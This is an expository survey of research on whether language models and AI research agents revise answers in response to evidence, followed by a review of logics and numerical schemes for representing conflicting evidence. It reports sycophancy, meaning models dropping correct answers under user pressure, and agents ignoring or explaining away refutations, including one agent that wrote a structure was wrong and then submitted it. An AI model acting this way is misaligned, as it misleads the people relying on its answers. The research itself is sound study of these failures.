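Models also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer because a user objects. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) defines a model as sycophantic if it would have answered differently had the user taken the other side, given the same facts in the prompt. Revising an answer because of new evidence or a good argument does not count.

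Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured two kinds of answer change in four open models from 2024 and 2025, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. If a model's first answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" If it was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right answer.

| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | The same note, presented as the user's opinion |
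| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 54% | 40% |

The two Llama models changed their answers more readily for a user who gave no evidence than for a note that contained evidence. All four models gave the note's content less weight when it was presented as the user's own claim, which may be reasonable, since a reference note is usually more reliable than an opinion.

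The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B gave way by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced how often the model corrected itself after a reference note by 54 points. The two Llama models and Gemma showed a similar trade-off on three of the four datasets. Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure best before the training, gave way more often after it. But on a set of questions about little-known people and things, the same training made Llama-3.1-8B better at both resisting pressure and correcting itself.

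Training on both goals at once helped, but the two abilities still failed to improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues found that, of the 50 neurons that contributed most to giving way on one dataset, between 32 and 45 were also among the 50 that contributed most to justified revision. This overlap may explain why changing one behaviour changes the other. However, they identified both sets of neurons by comparing a model that had received a reply with one that had not, so some of the shared neurons may respond to any reply.

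*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) makes it easier to tell whether a model is responding to pressure or to evidence. In its task, a model estimates which of two states is true from signals of known reliability, and then a user disagrees. The user's stated reliability determines how much the disagreement should count. A user who is right only half the time provides no evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1), so the model should not change its estimate. Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, changed its answer for such a user 54% of the time, only slightly less often than for a reliable user (60%).

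When Yang and Yeung trained this model only to resist pressure, it resisted every time, even when the pressure was worded in new ways, but it updated on real evidence just 1% of the time. A test of sycophancy alone would have given it a perfect score, so they propose reporting two numbers for every model, one for resisting pressure and one for updating on evidence.

The paper's own method requires no training. It runs the model on the prompt with the pressure removed, then copies part of the model's internal activity into a run on the original prompt. This scored 100% for both resistance and updating, but it works only if someone can remove the pressure without removing the evidence. A version that needs only one run scored 73% for resistance and 97% for updating.

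Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, propose using separate rewards to train models to resist pressure and to follow evidence. For each question, they had a language model write two texts supporting opposite answers. Before training, they recorded how the model to be trained responded to each text without pressure. During training, a user who claims authority always pushes the same answer, while the text may support either side. One reward is for not contradicting the unpressured answer to the text in the prompt, and another is for agreeing with it. Because the right answer changes with the text, a model can't earn these rewards by sticking to one answer. Other terms reward siding with the text when it opposes the user, penalise hedging or agreeing with the user, and reward accuracy on factual questions.

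Training improved both abilities in five open models. On questions of opinion, Mistral-7B's drift under pressure fell from 0.081 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference between its answers to opposing texts rose from 0.19 to 0.27. The training uses the model's own unpressured answer as the standard, so if that answer misreads the text, the reward preserves the misreading.

These results don't contradict the trade-off that Ma and colleagues found, because Mohsin and colleagues tested something different. They put the evidence in the prompt from the start, so the model never has to take back an answer.

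## Do AI research agents abandon refuted hypotheses?

An *AI research agent* is a language model that repeatedly runs an experiment or some code, reads the result and decides what to do next. A *scaffold* is the software around the model that formats its prompts and runs its tools. Evidence in a research project arrives piece by piece, so the agent often has to take back an earlier conclusion.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Four domains mostly require carrying out a known procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, requires searching through many possible routes. The other three require an agent to form and test hypotheses to identify unknown ions in a solution, work out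 a molecule's structure from its spectra, or infer a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, each in two simple scaffolds.

### Turning traces into graphs

A *trace* is the record of an agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn a sample of traces into graphs in two passes. It first labelled each step as, for example, a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence or judgement. It then drew arrows between steps to show that a test addressed a hypothesis, a result contradicted one, or a new hypothesis replaced an old one. Every label and arrow needed a supporting quotation from the trace.

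A program then searched the graphs for predefined patterns. In 68% of traces, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 71%, it never updated a belief. The agent revised a hypothesis because evidence had refuted it in only 26% of traces. The rates differed considerably between models.

| Pattern found in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence gathered but not used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
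| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| No hypothesis revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |

(A passage in the paper's appendix puts the last row at 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, which does not fit the overall rate of 26%.)

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left a contradiction unresolved while identifying a molecule. It had proposed a structure containing an isopropyl group, whose two equivalent CH₃ units contribute six hydrogens to one signal in the spectrum. When the agent simulated the structure's spectrum, it saw a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. It wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations are approximate.

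The agent had blamed an auxiliary assumption, that the simulator was accurate. An inaccurate simulator could put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogens follows from the proposed structure, so even a perfect simulator would have shown six.

### What the rates measure

The 68% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the annotation rules count every tool result as evidence, even a list of files, and put a whole trace in this category if even one result goes unused. That may be why the rate was higher in procedural domains (82%) than in those that require hypotheses (60%), and why it was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the most tool calls.

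The 71% figure includes traces in which the agent's first hypothesis was right or no contrary evidence arrived. Unresolved contradictions, the closest of these patterns to counterevidence suppression, appeared in 8% to 24% of traces, depending on the model.

The annotation method may also have inflated the count of unused evidence. The annotating model processed 20 messages at a time, so it could miss a link between a result and a much later conclusion, and it was instructed to omit uncertain links. Three experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of its annotations, but checking existing annotations is a better way to find wrong links than missing ones.

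Agents can also change course without saying so. The paper's example of a fixed belief is a GPT-4o run in which the agent mistook a folder for a file while setting up a simulation. According to the annotation, the agent never revised this belief, but a later version of its script pointed to a file inside that folder, so it had apparently corrected the mistake. An agent can also write that it has changed course when it hasn't, since a written explanation does not always reflect what produced an answer.

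In another experiment in the same study, which did not depend on annotation, the researchers started agents partway through earlier runs, on tasks that agents solved only some of the time. Agents that took over a failed run one or two steps before its end succeeded at most 12% of the time in ion identification and molecular structure, but at least 40% of the time in a procedural domain, building a machine-learning model. This suggests that agents rarely escape a mistaken line of reasoning late in a project. However, agents identifying ions also inherited whatever the failed run had left of a limited sample, so they may have had less opportunity to recover.

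Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better scaffolds cannot fix these problems. They measured each language model's reasoning ability with separate questions. In their statistical model of task success, this ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. Both figures concern task success, which is different from willingness to revise a hypothesis. The two scaffolds were also similar, and neither had a separate critic or a planner. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), explicit belief revision "did not emerge spontaneously from planning alone", which is one reason to try giving agents a record of their hypotheses.

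The cause might be the training data. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that shares two authors with the trace study, points out that published papers mostly leave out the hypotheses researchers tried and dropped. Models trained on those papers therefore get few examples of when to give up a hypothesis. The position paper cites a 2016 experiment as evidence that records of failure are useful. In that experiment, a model trained with unpublished failed syntheses chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did. The position paper did not test whether such records would make language models revise their hypotheses more often.

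GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and much stronger models have replaced both. The rates apply to those models in simple scaffolds, and newer agents may do better.

### Changing the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models with a method that does not require reading traces. They edited the data behind a question and checked whether the answer changed. Their main test used 18 multiple-choice questions about measurements of gene activity in single cells. One question asks which of four genes identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The correct answer is PECAM1, and the original data support it. The researchers made three altered versions of the data:

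- A *harmless* edit shuffles the cells and genes and renames identifiers, so the data still support PECAM1.
- A *withdrawal* deletes PECAM1, so the data no longer settle the question.
- A *reversal* swaps the values of PECAM1 with those of PAX7, another of the four options, so the data now support PAX7.

For each question, the researchers chose a statistic in advance to show which answer the data support, and recalculated it after every edit. They then started a fresh agent on each version, with the same prompt and no web access.

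The three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) kept their answer 98% of the time after a harmless edit to the data, as often as when they repeated a question on unedited data. Any higher rate of change was therefore a response to the evidence. When an edit reversed the evidence, they gave the newly supported answer in 61% of runs and kept the old one in 30%. Two GPT-5.6 models behaved similarly.

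A single trace cannot show whether an agent's answer depended on its analysis. Two agents could run the same analysis on the original data and both answer PECAM1, one because of the result and the other because it would have said PECAM1 whatever the result. Their traces could be identical, and the difference would appear only when the data changed. In one withdrawal run, Opus 5.5 reported that PECAM1 was missing from the data, then chose it as "the only option left".

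Only the reversals test how agents treat counterevidence, because a withdrawal removes evidence without adding any against the old answer. An agent that has to choose an answer after a withdrawal can reasonably fall back on prior knowledge. When the researchers added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the Claude models chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never when they had the original data.

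Even there, keeping the old answer can be good reasoning. In one reversal, the researchers altered the data so that the gene for rhodopsin (RHO), a light-sensitive protein, appeared most active in the eye's cone cells instead of its rod cells. Sonnet 5 noticed this, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from known biology. It was right to suspect the column. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that the gene is most active in rods and 99% sure that the file is labelled correctly. After the agent sees the altered data, Gershman's formula puts its confidence in rods at 91% and its confidence in the labels at 9%.

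This defence does not cover all the cases. Most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Some reversals only changed the proportions of different cell types, which would not surprise a biologist, and agents followed those only slightly more often, in 67% of runs. The agents did seem to notice that something was wrong, since only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer claimed that the data fully supported their answer, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal.

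The researchers also tested whether prior knowledge was responsible by replacing gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The data still supported the same answers, but the agents could no longer recognise the genes.

| Model | Correct without data, real names | Correct without data, codes | Followed the reversal, real names | Followed the reversal, codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
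| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 37% | 43% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 3% | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 30% | 53% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87% | 27% | 53% | 87% |

The agents could evidently analyse the reversed data, and they mostly drew the conclusions it supported once they had no earlier belief that conflicted with it. On the original data, the Claude models were about as accurate with codes (91%) as with names (94%), so the codes had not made the questions much easier or harder.

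This is good evidence that prior beliefs compete with data in current agents. It does not show that the agents give data too little weight, because an agent that weighed the data correctly could give the same answers if its prior were strong enough. The beliefs tested also came from training. Every run started afresh, so no agent had to give up a hypothesis it had proposed itself.

### Familiar laws and altered ones

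*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) avoids the suspicion that a file was mislabelled by using simulated worlds in which the altered data are true. Its benchmark, Synthetic Universes, pairs simulations of familiar physical laws with simulations of slightly different ones. In the altered version of gravity, the force falls with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. In the altered version of drag, resistance grows with speed to the power 1.6 instead of in direct proportion. The agent, which ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, received a table of observations with neutral variable names and had to state the law.

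Chauhan scored each answer on whether the proposed law predicted the rest of the motion and a new motion with different starting conditions, and separately on whether it was the law that had generated the data.

In one altered-drag trial, the agent fitted the exponent freely and got about 1.54, close to the true value of 1.6. It then reported the familiar law, with an exponent of 1, because that was simpler. This answer passed the prediction test because its errors, 0.023 and 0.084, were below the limit of 0.10. The agent passed that test in all five altered-drag trials but recovered the altered law in only one.

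The agent set aside evidence it had found against the familiar law. Preferring a simpler law is defensible when it predicts almost as well, so whether the agent made a mistake depends on how clearly the observations distinguished the two laws. Chauhan had designed a check for this but had not completed it.

Agents gave up the familiar inverse-square law of gravity, and in four of five trials they recovered an exponent near 2.3. One agent rejected the law because the orbiting body's closest point to the centre kept shifting, the same kind of evidence astronomers had found in Mercury's orbit. Only one of the five answers passed the prediction test, possibly because small errors in the fitted numbers grow over many orbits.

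These results do not establish any effect of prior belief. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, and only 2 of those used familiar laws. Agents recovered the law in both trials with familiar laws and in 5 of the 20 with altered laws. Two trials are far too few for a comparison, and some altered laws may simply be harder to find.

Agents may be better at rejecting a claim they were given than at questioning one of their own. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light reaches a simulated detector. In five runs, the prompt falsely stated that electrons produce a larger share of early light. All five agents measured this share, found it about twice as large for muons, and said the statement was wrong.

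One of the five then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and defended it with claims that its own results contradicted. It attributed a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds to the geometry of the muon's path, but the total spread it had measured at the closest distance was only 6.7 nanoseconds. One case in five runs is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that an agent can reject one refuted claim and defend another in the same project.

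### Newer models on real research

Current models seem able to avoid the crudest form of the problem, which is calling a refuted claim supported. In *NIBench*, Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra raw data from a large Alzheimer's study and asked whether the data supported 36 claims, contradicted them or left them undetermined. Each model judged every claim three times. Each matched the experts' answers in 73.1% of cases, compared with 59.3% for Opus and 40.7% for Astra without the data. Neither model ever called a contradicted claim supported, or a supported one contradicted.

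Their errors were in judging how much the evidence could show. Opus was too certain in 18 judgements and too cautious in 11, while Astra was too certain in 7 and too cautious in 22. In one case, 6 of 36 people with two biological signs of Alzheimer's developed dementia, compared with 2 of more than 340 people without them. Astra called the link undetermined in all three runs because so few people had developed dementia, although its own statistical analysis supported the link. Astra gave the evidence too little weight, but general caution would explain this just as well as attachment to a hypothesis would.

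Data sometimes made Opus less accurate. On claims about the build-up of tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's, its accuracy fell from 75% without data to 67% with it. Opus changed its answers in response to the data, but several of the changes were wrong.

In longer projects, an agent has time to build on its own mistakes. *SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collects 248 decisions, from 26 research projects, in which senior scientists corrected an agent's plan. In 65 of them, the agent had kept a hypothesis or search strategy after earlier experiments had shown what should change.

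In one project, an agent fitting a cloth simulation set four of the six parameters to zero. Nobody had measured those parameters, but the agent kept this choice from run to run until it looked like an established rule. When the best fits reached the limits of the search range, a sign that something was wrong, the agent proposed searching the other two parameters more finely. The senior scientist told it to fit all six. The agent's mistake resembles double updating, since it treated its earlier assumption as a reason to keep making it.

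The researchers then showed newer models the agent's original plan and the corrected one, without saying which was which, and asked them to choose. The models made each choice both with and without the project's records from before the correction.

| Model | Chose the corrected plan, with records | Chose the corrected plan, without records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% |
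| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% |

Researchers who were new to the projects chose the corrected plan 73.4% of the time, with the records and an AI assistant available.

The researchers built the set from decisions that a human had already corrected, and kept mainly those on which the same five models gave varying answers, so these scores don't estimate how often agents make such mistakes. Comparing the two columns is more informative because both use the same decisions. Every model scored lower with the records, although Astra's difference could be due to chance.

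Part of the problem seems to be that the records contained the original agent's explanations as well as its observations. In another project, a small language model had scored zero on three sets of programming tasks, and the agent planned to switch to a larger one. According to a progress note, earlier checks had ruled out a fault in the scoring. Claude Opus 5 accepted the note and supported the plan. But the scoring program had never extracted the model's answers from its output, so the zeros did not measure the model's ability.

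Asking the models to reconsider had mixed results. Across all five models, a first review corrected 422 wrong choices but made 302 right ones wrong. A second review corrected 264 and made 305 right ones wrong. In the scoring case, Opus flagged the scoring program as possibly faulty on its first review and switched to the corrected plan, but returned to the original plan on its second.

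## How can a system represent evidence for and against the same claim?

The simplest way for an agent to record its evidence about a hypothesis is as a single probability, but the same probability can reflect very different amounts of evidence. Suppose a system estimates how often a treatment works, counting successes as evidence for it and failures as evidence against it. Its best estimate of the success rate is 0.5 whether it has seen no results, three successes and three failures, or 300 of each.

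The difference matters when another result arrives. If the system began by treating every success rate as equally probable, its estimate after one more success should be 0.67 in the first case, 0.56 in the second and 0.501 in the third. A system that stored only the 0.5 can't determine which of these is right. *Formalization of Evidence* (Wang, 2011) argues that a single number can express inconclusive evidence but lacks the information needed to revise the belief it measures.

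### Belnap's four values

In 1977, the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer that answers questions using reports from several sources, each generally reliable but sometimes wrong. Panti describes this logic in *Multi-valued Logics*. In effect, the computer marks a claim "true" when a source asserts it and "false" when a source denies it. A claim with one mark has the value *true* or *false*, a claim with both marks has the value *both*, and a claim with no marks has the value *neither*.

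"Both" is the simplest example of a *conflict state*, a record that a claim has evidence both for and against it. It distinguishes equal evidence on each side, such as (3, 3), from no evidence, (0, 0), whereas a probability of 0.5 could represent either. A conflict state describes the evidence the computer has received, and the claim itself need not be contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) notes that someone can reason with contradictory information without believing that any contradiction is true.

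Belnap needed a new logic because classical logic lets anything follow from a contradiction. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko (2024), in *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics*, give the example of a university database that lists Ann both as an associate professor and as the head of a chair. Its rules say that the head of a chair is a full professor and that no full professor is an associate professor. The database therefore implies that Ann is an associate professor and that she isn't. A classical program can then prove that Ann is a course:

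1. Ann is an associate professor.
2. Therefore, Ann is an associate professor or Ann is a course.
3. Ann is not an associate professor.
4. Therefore, Ann is a course.

Line 2 follows because an "or" statement is true if either half is true, and line 4 follows by eliminating the first half. The same steps would prove any other claim, which is why logicians call this *explosion*.

Belnap's rules for combining claims block the last step. "Not" changes a "true" mark to "false" and a "false" mark to "true". An "or" statement is marked "true" if either half is, and "false" only if both halves are. An "and" statement is marked "true" only if both halves are, and "false" if either half is. Since "Ann is an associate professor" has both marks, lines 1 and 3 are each marked "true". Line 2 is too, but only because of its first half. No source has asserted that Ann is a course, so line 4 has no "true"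 mark and doesn't follow, which keeps the contradiction about Ann's rank from spreading to unrelated claims.

Cleaning the database cannot fully replace this protection, because no general algorithm can find every contradiction. Scientists also sometimes work with theories they know to be inconsistent. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons orbit without radiating energy, but the model relied on Maxwell's equations, which imply that orbiting electrons must radiate. Physicists used the model without inferring from this contradiction that every claim about electrons was true.

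The protection also blocks an inference that is often useful. Someone who knows that the keys are on the table or in a coat pocket, and then finds the table empty, should check the pocket. Belnap's logic doesn't generally allow the inference that the keys are in the pocket, since "the keys are on the table" might have both marks. However, a program that can inspect the marks can recover the inference. If that claim has a "false" mark and no "true" mark, then the "true" mark on the "or" statement must come from the other half. The conflict state therefore helps the program identify which claims it can safely use to eliminate alternatives.

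This only works if the program can check the marks. Bienvenu and colleagues found that earlier query languages for four-valued databases could check whether a claim had a "true" mark but not whether that was its only mark. For one important class of databases, these languages gave the same answers as a system that ignored every negative rule, such as the rule that no full professor is an associate professor, so the stored conflicts had no effect on the answers. Bienvenu and colleagues' own language can retrieve claims with only positive evidence, and for the same class of databases, its queries are no harder to answer in the worst case than ordinary ones.

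A different approach considers every way of deleting just enough entries to make the database consistent, and accepts only the conclusions that hold in every resulting version. In Ann's case, deleting any one of three entries is enough: her rank, her headship, or the entry saying that the unit she heads is a chair. Ann is a professor in all three versions but an associate professor in only two. The answer about Ann is sensible, but it doesn't show on its own that the entries disagreed.

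### Asking a language model both questions

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built a version of Belnap's computer that gets its marks from a language model. They asked the model in one prompt whether it could verify a claim, and in another whether it could refute it. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 800 proposed answers, half of them correct, to factual and scientific questions.

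About 30% of the judgements were "both" and between 11% and 20% were "neither". The models gave a clear verdict in 50% to 59% of cases, depending on the question set and the size of the model. In those cases, they scored about 0.06 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than when they gave a single true-or-false verdict on every answer. Part of this gain may come from skipping difficult questions. A fairer comparison would let the single-verdict method skip the same number.

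The values, including the "both" that marks a conflict, also depended heavily on the judging model. In one comparison, GPT models assigned "both" to 59% of answers and "neither" to about 0.1%, while Claude models assigned "both" to 20% and "neither" to 30%. The models judged the same answers, so much of the difference probably comes from how readily each one outputs "yes" when asked whether it can verify or refute something.

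The method kept contradictions local. In a demonstration about the safety of medicines, the program started with 228 statements and inferred 712 more. The model's marks revealed 92 contradictions, some of them medically serious, such as an inference that opioids are not addictive, and the program could continue reasoning despite them. However, to keep values stable during a proof, the program permanently stores the model's first verdict on each basic claim, so a better verdict later would not change the marks.

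Belnap's logic has no degrees, so a claim with 999 assertions and one denial has the same value as a claim with three of each. New reports can only add marks, so a claim that reaches "both" stays there. A conflict can also disappear when claims are combined. If one half of an "and" statement has the value "both" and the other has the value "neither", the whole statement is "false", because it has a "false" mark from the first half and no "true" mark from the second.

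### Counting each side

Replacing the marks with counts solves the first problem. Goertzel (2021), in *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation*, does this for OpenCog, an AI project that stores separate amounts of positive and negative evidence for each claim. The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which Pei Wang designed for reasoning with limited knowledge and computing power, uses the same two amounts. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, gives its definitions:

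**frequency = positive evidence ÷ total evidence**

**confidence = total evidence ÷ (total evidence + k)**

The constant k is usually 1. For (3, 3), frequency is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, and confidence is 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86.

| Evidence for and against | Belnap's value | Frequency | Confidence | Frequency after one more observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | Neither | Undefined | 0 | 0 or 1 |
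| (3, 3) | Both | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.43 or 0.57 |
| (300, 300) | Both | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.499 or 0.501 |

The last column shows how confidence limits the effect of the next observation. In the second row, the two possible frequencies are 3 ÷ 7 and 4 ÷ 7, which differ by 1 ÷ 7, or about 0.14. This difference equals 1 minus the confidence, so the next observation can barely change the frequency of a high-confidence claim. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a page on Temple University's website, adds that high confidence doesn't mean the frequency is closer to the true probability.

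The two numbers also distinguish a false claim from an unknown one. In NARS, a claim that all the evidence contradicts has a frequency of 0 and a positive confidence, while a claim that the system has never encountered has a confidence of 0. Many databases treat anything they don't contain as false, which removes this distinction.

Pereira and Pinto's *Collaborative vs. Conflicting Learning, Evolution and Argumentation* applies a similar separation to learning rules from examples. A program that learns only which actions are allowed will treat every other action as forbidden, including those it has never tried. Their method learns one set of rules for "allowed" and another for "forbidden". An action that neither set covers is unknown, so the program can identify where it needs to explore. If both sets cover an action, each counts as an exception to the other, so the program can't conclude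 that the action is both allowed and forbidden.

Confidence depends only on the amount of evidence, so it can rise even when the evidence conflicts. Suppose one laboratory reports 9 observations for a claim and 1 against, and another reports 1 for and 9 against. Each report alone has a confidence of 0.91. Pooling them gives 10 observations for and 10 against, with a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.95. A program that looks for conflicts therefore has to check whether both counts are large.

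Goertzel connects the counts to Belnap's values by dividing each count by the number of situations in which the system could have made an observation. The result (1, 0) corresponds to "true", (0, 1) to "false", (1, 1) to "both" and (0, 0) to "neither". The two numbers can add up to anything from 0 to 2, because one situation can supply evidence both for and against the claim.

The same counts of evidence can mean different things depending on how many situations they come from. Suppose 300 test results support a claim and 300 oppose it, giving counts of (300, 300). If 600 patients had one test each, dividing by 600 gives (0.5, 0.5), which could be ordinary variation between patients. If 300 patients each had two tests that disagreed, dividing by 300 gives (1, 1), which means the evidence is contradictory for every patient. But averages can still hide contradictions. If 300 patients had two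 conflicting tests and another 300 had no test, the result is again (0.5, 0.5), and only the individual patients' records distinguish this from the first case.

The counts can also be wrong because observations are misread. *Paraconsistent Foundations for Quantum Probability* (Goertzel, 2021) allows for this by treating the counts as uncertain, so that a hundred sightings of hard rocks might include a few soft ones. Under its simplest assumptions, the errors cancel out on average. Those assumptions do not fit the learner in Rabin and Schrag's model, who misreads only contrary signals and would therefore add some of the negative evidence to the positive count.

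### Zadeh's two doctors

*Dempster–Shafer theory* separates ignorance from balanced evidence in another way. A source divides a total *mass* of 1 among the possible answers, and it can give mass to a group of answers without choosing between them. A doctor with no idea what is wrong would give all of it to the whole list of diseases. Dempster's rule combines two sources in four steps:

1. Multiply each mass from the first source by each mass from the second.
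2. Give each product to whatever answers the two sources have in common.
3. Add up the products for which they have no answer in common. This total is the *conflict*.
4. Discard the conflict and divide everything else by what remains, so that the masses add up to 1 again.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, objected to the fourth step with an example of two doctors' diagnoses. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, works through it. Doctor A assigns a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Doctor B assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

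| | B: concussion (0.99) | B: tumour (0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A: meningitis (0.99)** | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
| **A: tumour (0.01)** | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, tumour |

The conflict adds up to 0.9999. Discarding it leaves only the 0.0001 for a tumour, and dividing 0.0001 by itself gives 1. Under the rule, a tumour is therefore certain, although both doctors thought it very improbable. The rule would give the same answer if both doctors had been certain of a tumour.

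The simplest alternative is to omit the fourth step, as Philippe Smets did in his *transferable belief model*. The result is then 0.0001 for a tumour and 0.9999 for conflict, which gives the conflict state a numerical value. A value this high means that something in the setup is probably wrong: one of the doctors may be mistaken, the patient may have two conditions, or the right disease may be missing from the list.

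Other rules reassign the conflict. Ronald Yager's rule gives the 0.9999 to the whole list of diseases, meaning "undecided". This is cautious but makes a sharp disagreement look like a lack of evidence. The *disjunctive rule* assumes only that at least one doctor is right, so it gives each product to the union of the two doctors' answers. It assigns 0.9801 to "meningitis or concussion", which is close to what most people would conclude.

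Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that the odd answer comes from the inputs. Doctor A gave concussion zero probability, and Doctor B gave meningitis zero probability. If both doctors are completely reliable and the list of diseases is complete, a tumour is the only possibility left. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if we treat the doctors' numbers as independent evidence and start with the three diseases equally probable.

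Small changes to the inputs support this reply. If each doctor gives 0.98 to the favoured diagnosis and 0.01 to each of the others, the same rule gives the tumour a probability of 0.5%, and meningitis and concussion about 49.7% each. Keeping the original numbers but allowing a 1% chance that each doctor's opinion is worthless gives the tumour about 1.5%. The tutorial makes a similar point by modelling the case as a small network of beliefs. *Zadeh Example* reports that Dempster's rule then gives a realistic result that matches the disjunctive rule.

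Dezert, Tchamova and Han, on the other side, built an electronic circuit to combine the two doctors' masses physically and concluded that its output invalidates Dempster's rule. But the output follows from the assumptions built into the circuit, so it can't settle the dispute over which assumptions suit the doctors.

The reply from the rule's defenders is mostly right, but it depends on someone noticing that the inputs need correcting. The doctors' reliability is an auxiliary assumption, and the conflict of 0.9999 is the evidence against it, so discarding that number protects the assumption. A program can use Dempster's rule and still keep this evidence by reporting the conflict beside the final answer.

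### What a probability distribution already shows

Ordinary probability can handle all of this. Instead of storing one number, a Bayesian system can store a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible success rate. If the system starts by treating every rate as equally probable, then with (0, 0) there is a 95% chance that the rate lies between 2.5% and 97.5%. With (3, 3), the range is 18% to 82%, and with (300, 300) it is 46% to 54%.

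The two counts and the starting assumption determine this distribution completely, so paired evidence adds nothing to it. Objections to using a single probability are therefore not objections to Bayesian reasoning, and an ideal Bayesian might need no separate record of conflicts. Some supporters of NARS still see a difference. In the blog post *A non-equivalence between Non-Axiomatic Logic and Probability Theory*, digikar99 (2025) argues that a distribution describes uncertainty relative to a set of alternatives, while frequency and confidence describe one belief on its own. Frequency and confidence are therefore convenient for a system that hasn't worked out the alternatives.

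The calculation is different for a claim that has no success rate, such as "Ann is an associate professor". Suppose the system starts at even odds, and each report is independent and right 80% of the time, so each one changes the odds by a factor of 4. Three reports for the claim and three against cancel exactly, and so do 300 and 300. The probability is 50% in both cases, and one more report in favour should raise it to 80%. For such a claim, the system needs only the current probability to revise its belief, provided that it is right about the reports' accuracy and independence.

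Storing the number of reports for and against a claim, rather than only a single value such as 0.5, lets a system test its assumptions about those reports. If independent reports about the same claim are each right 80% of the time, six of them will split evenly about 8% of the time, so (3, 3) is unremarkable. The chance that 600 will split evenly is less than 1 in 10⁵⁹. A system that sees (300, 300) should therefore conclude that the reports are less reliable than it thought, that they are not independent, or that they are not all about the same thing.

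### Where the evidence came from

Counts of evidence for and against a claim can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. At least four histories could produce counts of 300 for and 300 against the claim that a treatment works.

| How the counts arose | What they mean | A sensible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The treatment works half the time, like a fair coin | Outcomes vary | Use 50% as the estimate |
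| One clinic reports 300 successes, another 300 failures | The sources disagree | Compare the clinics' methods |
| It worked for 300 younger patients and failed for 300 older ones | The claim is too broad | Make a separate claim for each group |
| The system received one success report 300 times and one failure report 300 times | The real counts are (1, 1) | Count each report once |

A system can identify the second and fourth histories from *provenance*, the record of where each piece of evidence came from. To identify the third, it also needs the conditions of each observation, in this case the patients' ages. Neither record is enough in every case. For example, if one clinic treats only younger patients and the other only older ones, provenance alone would suggest that the clinics disagree when both may be right.

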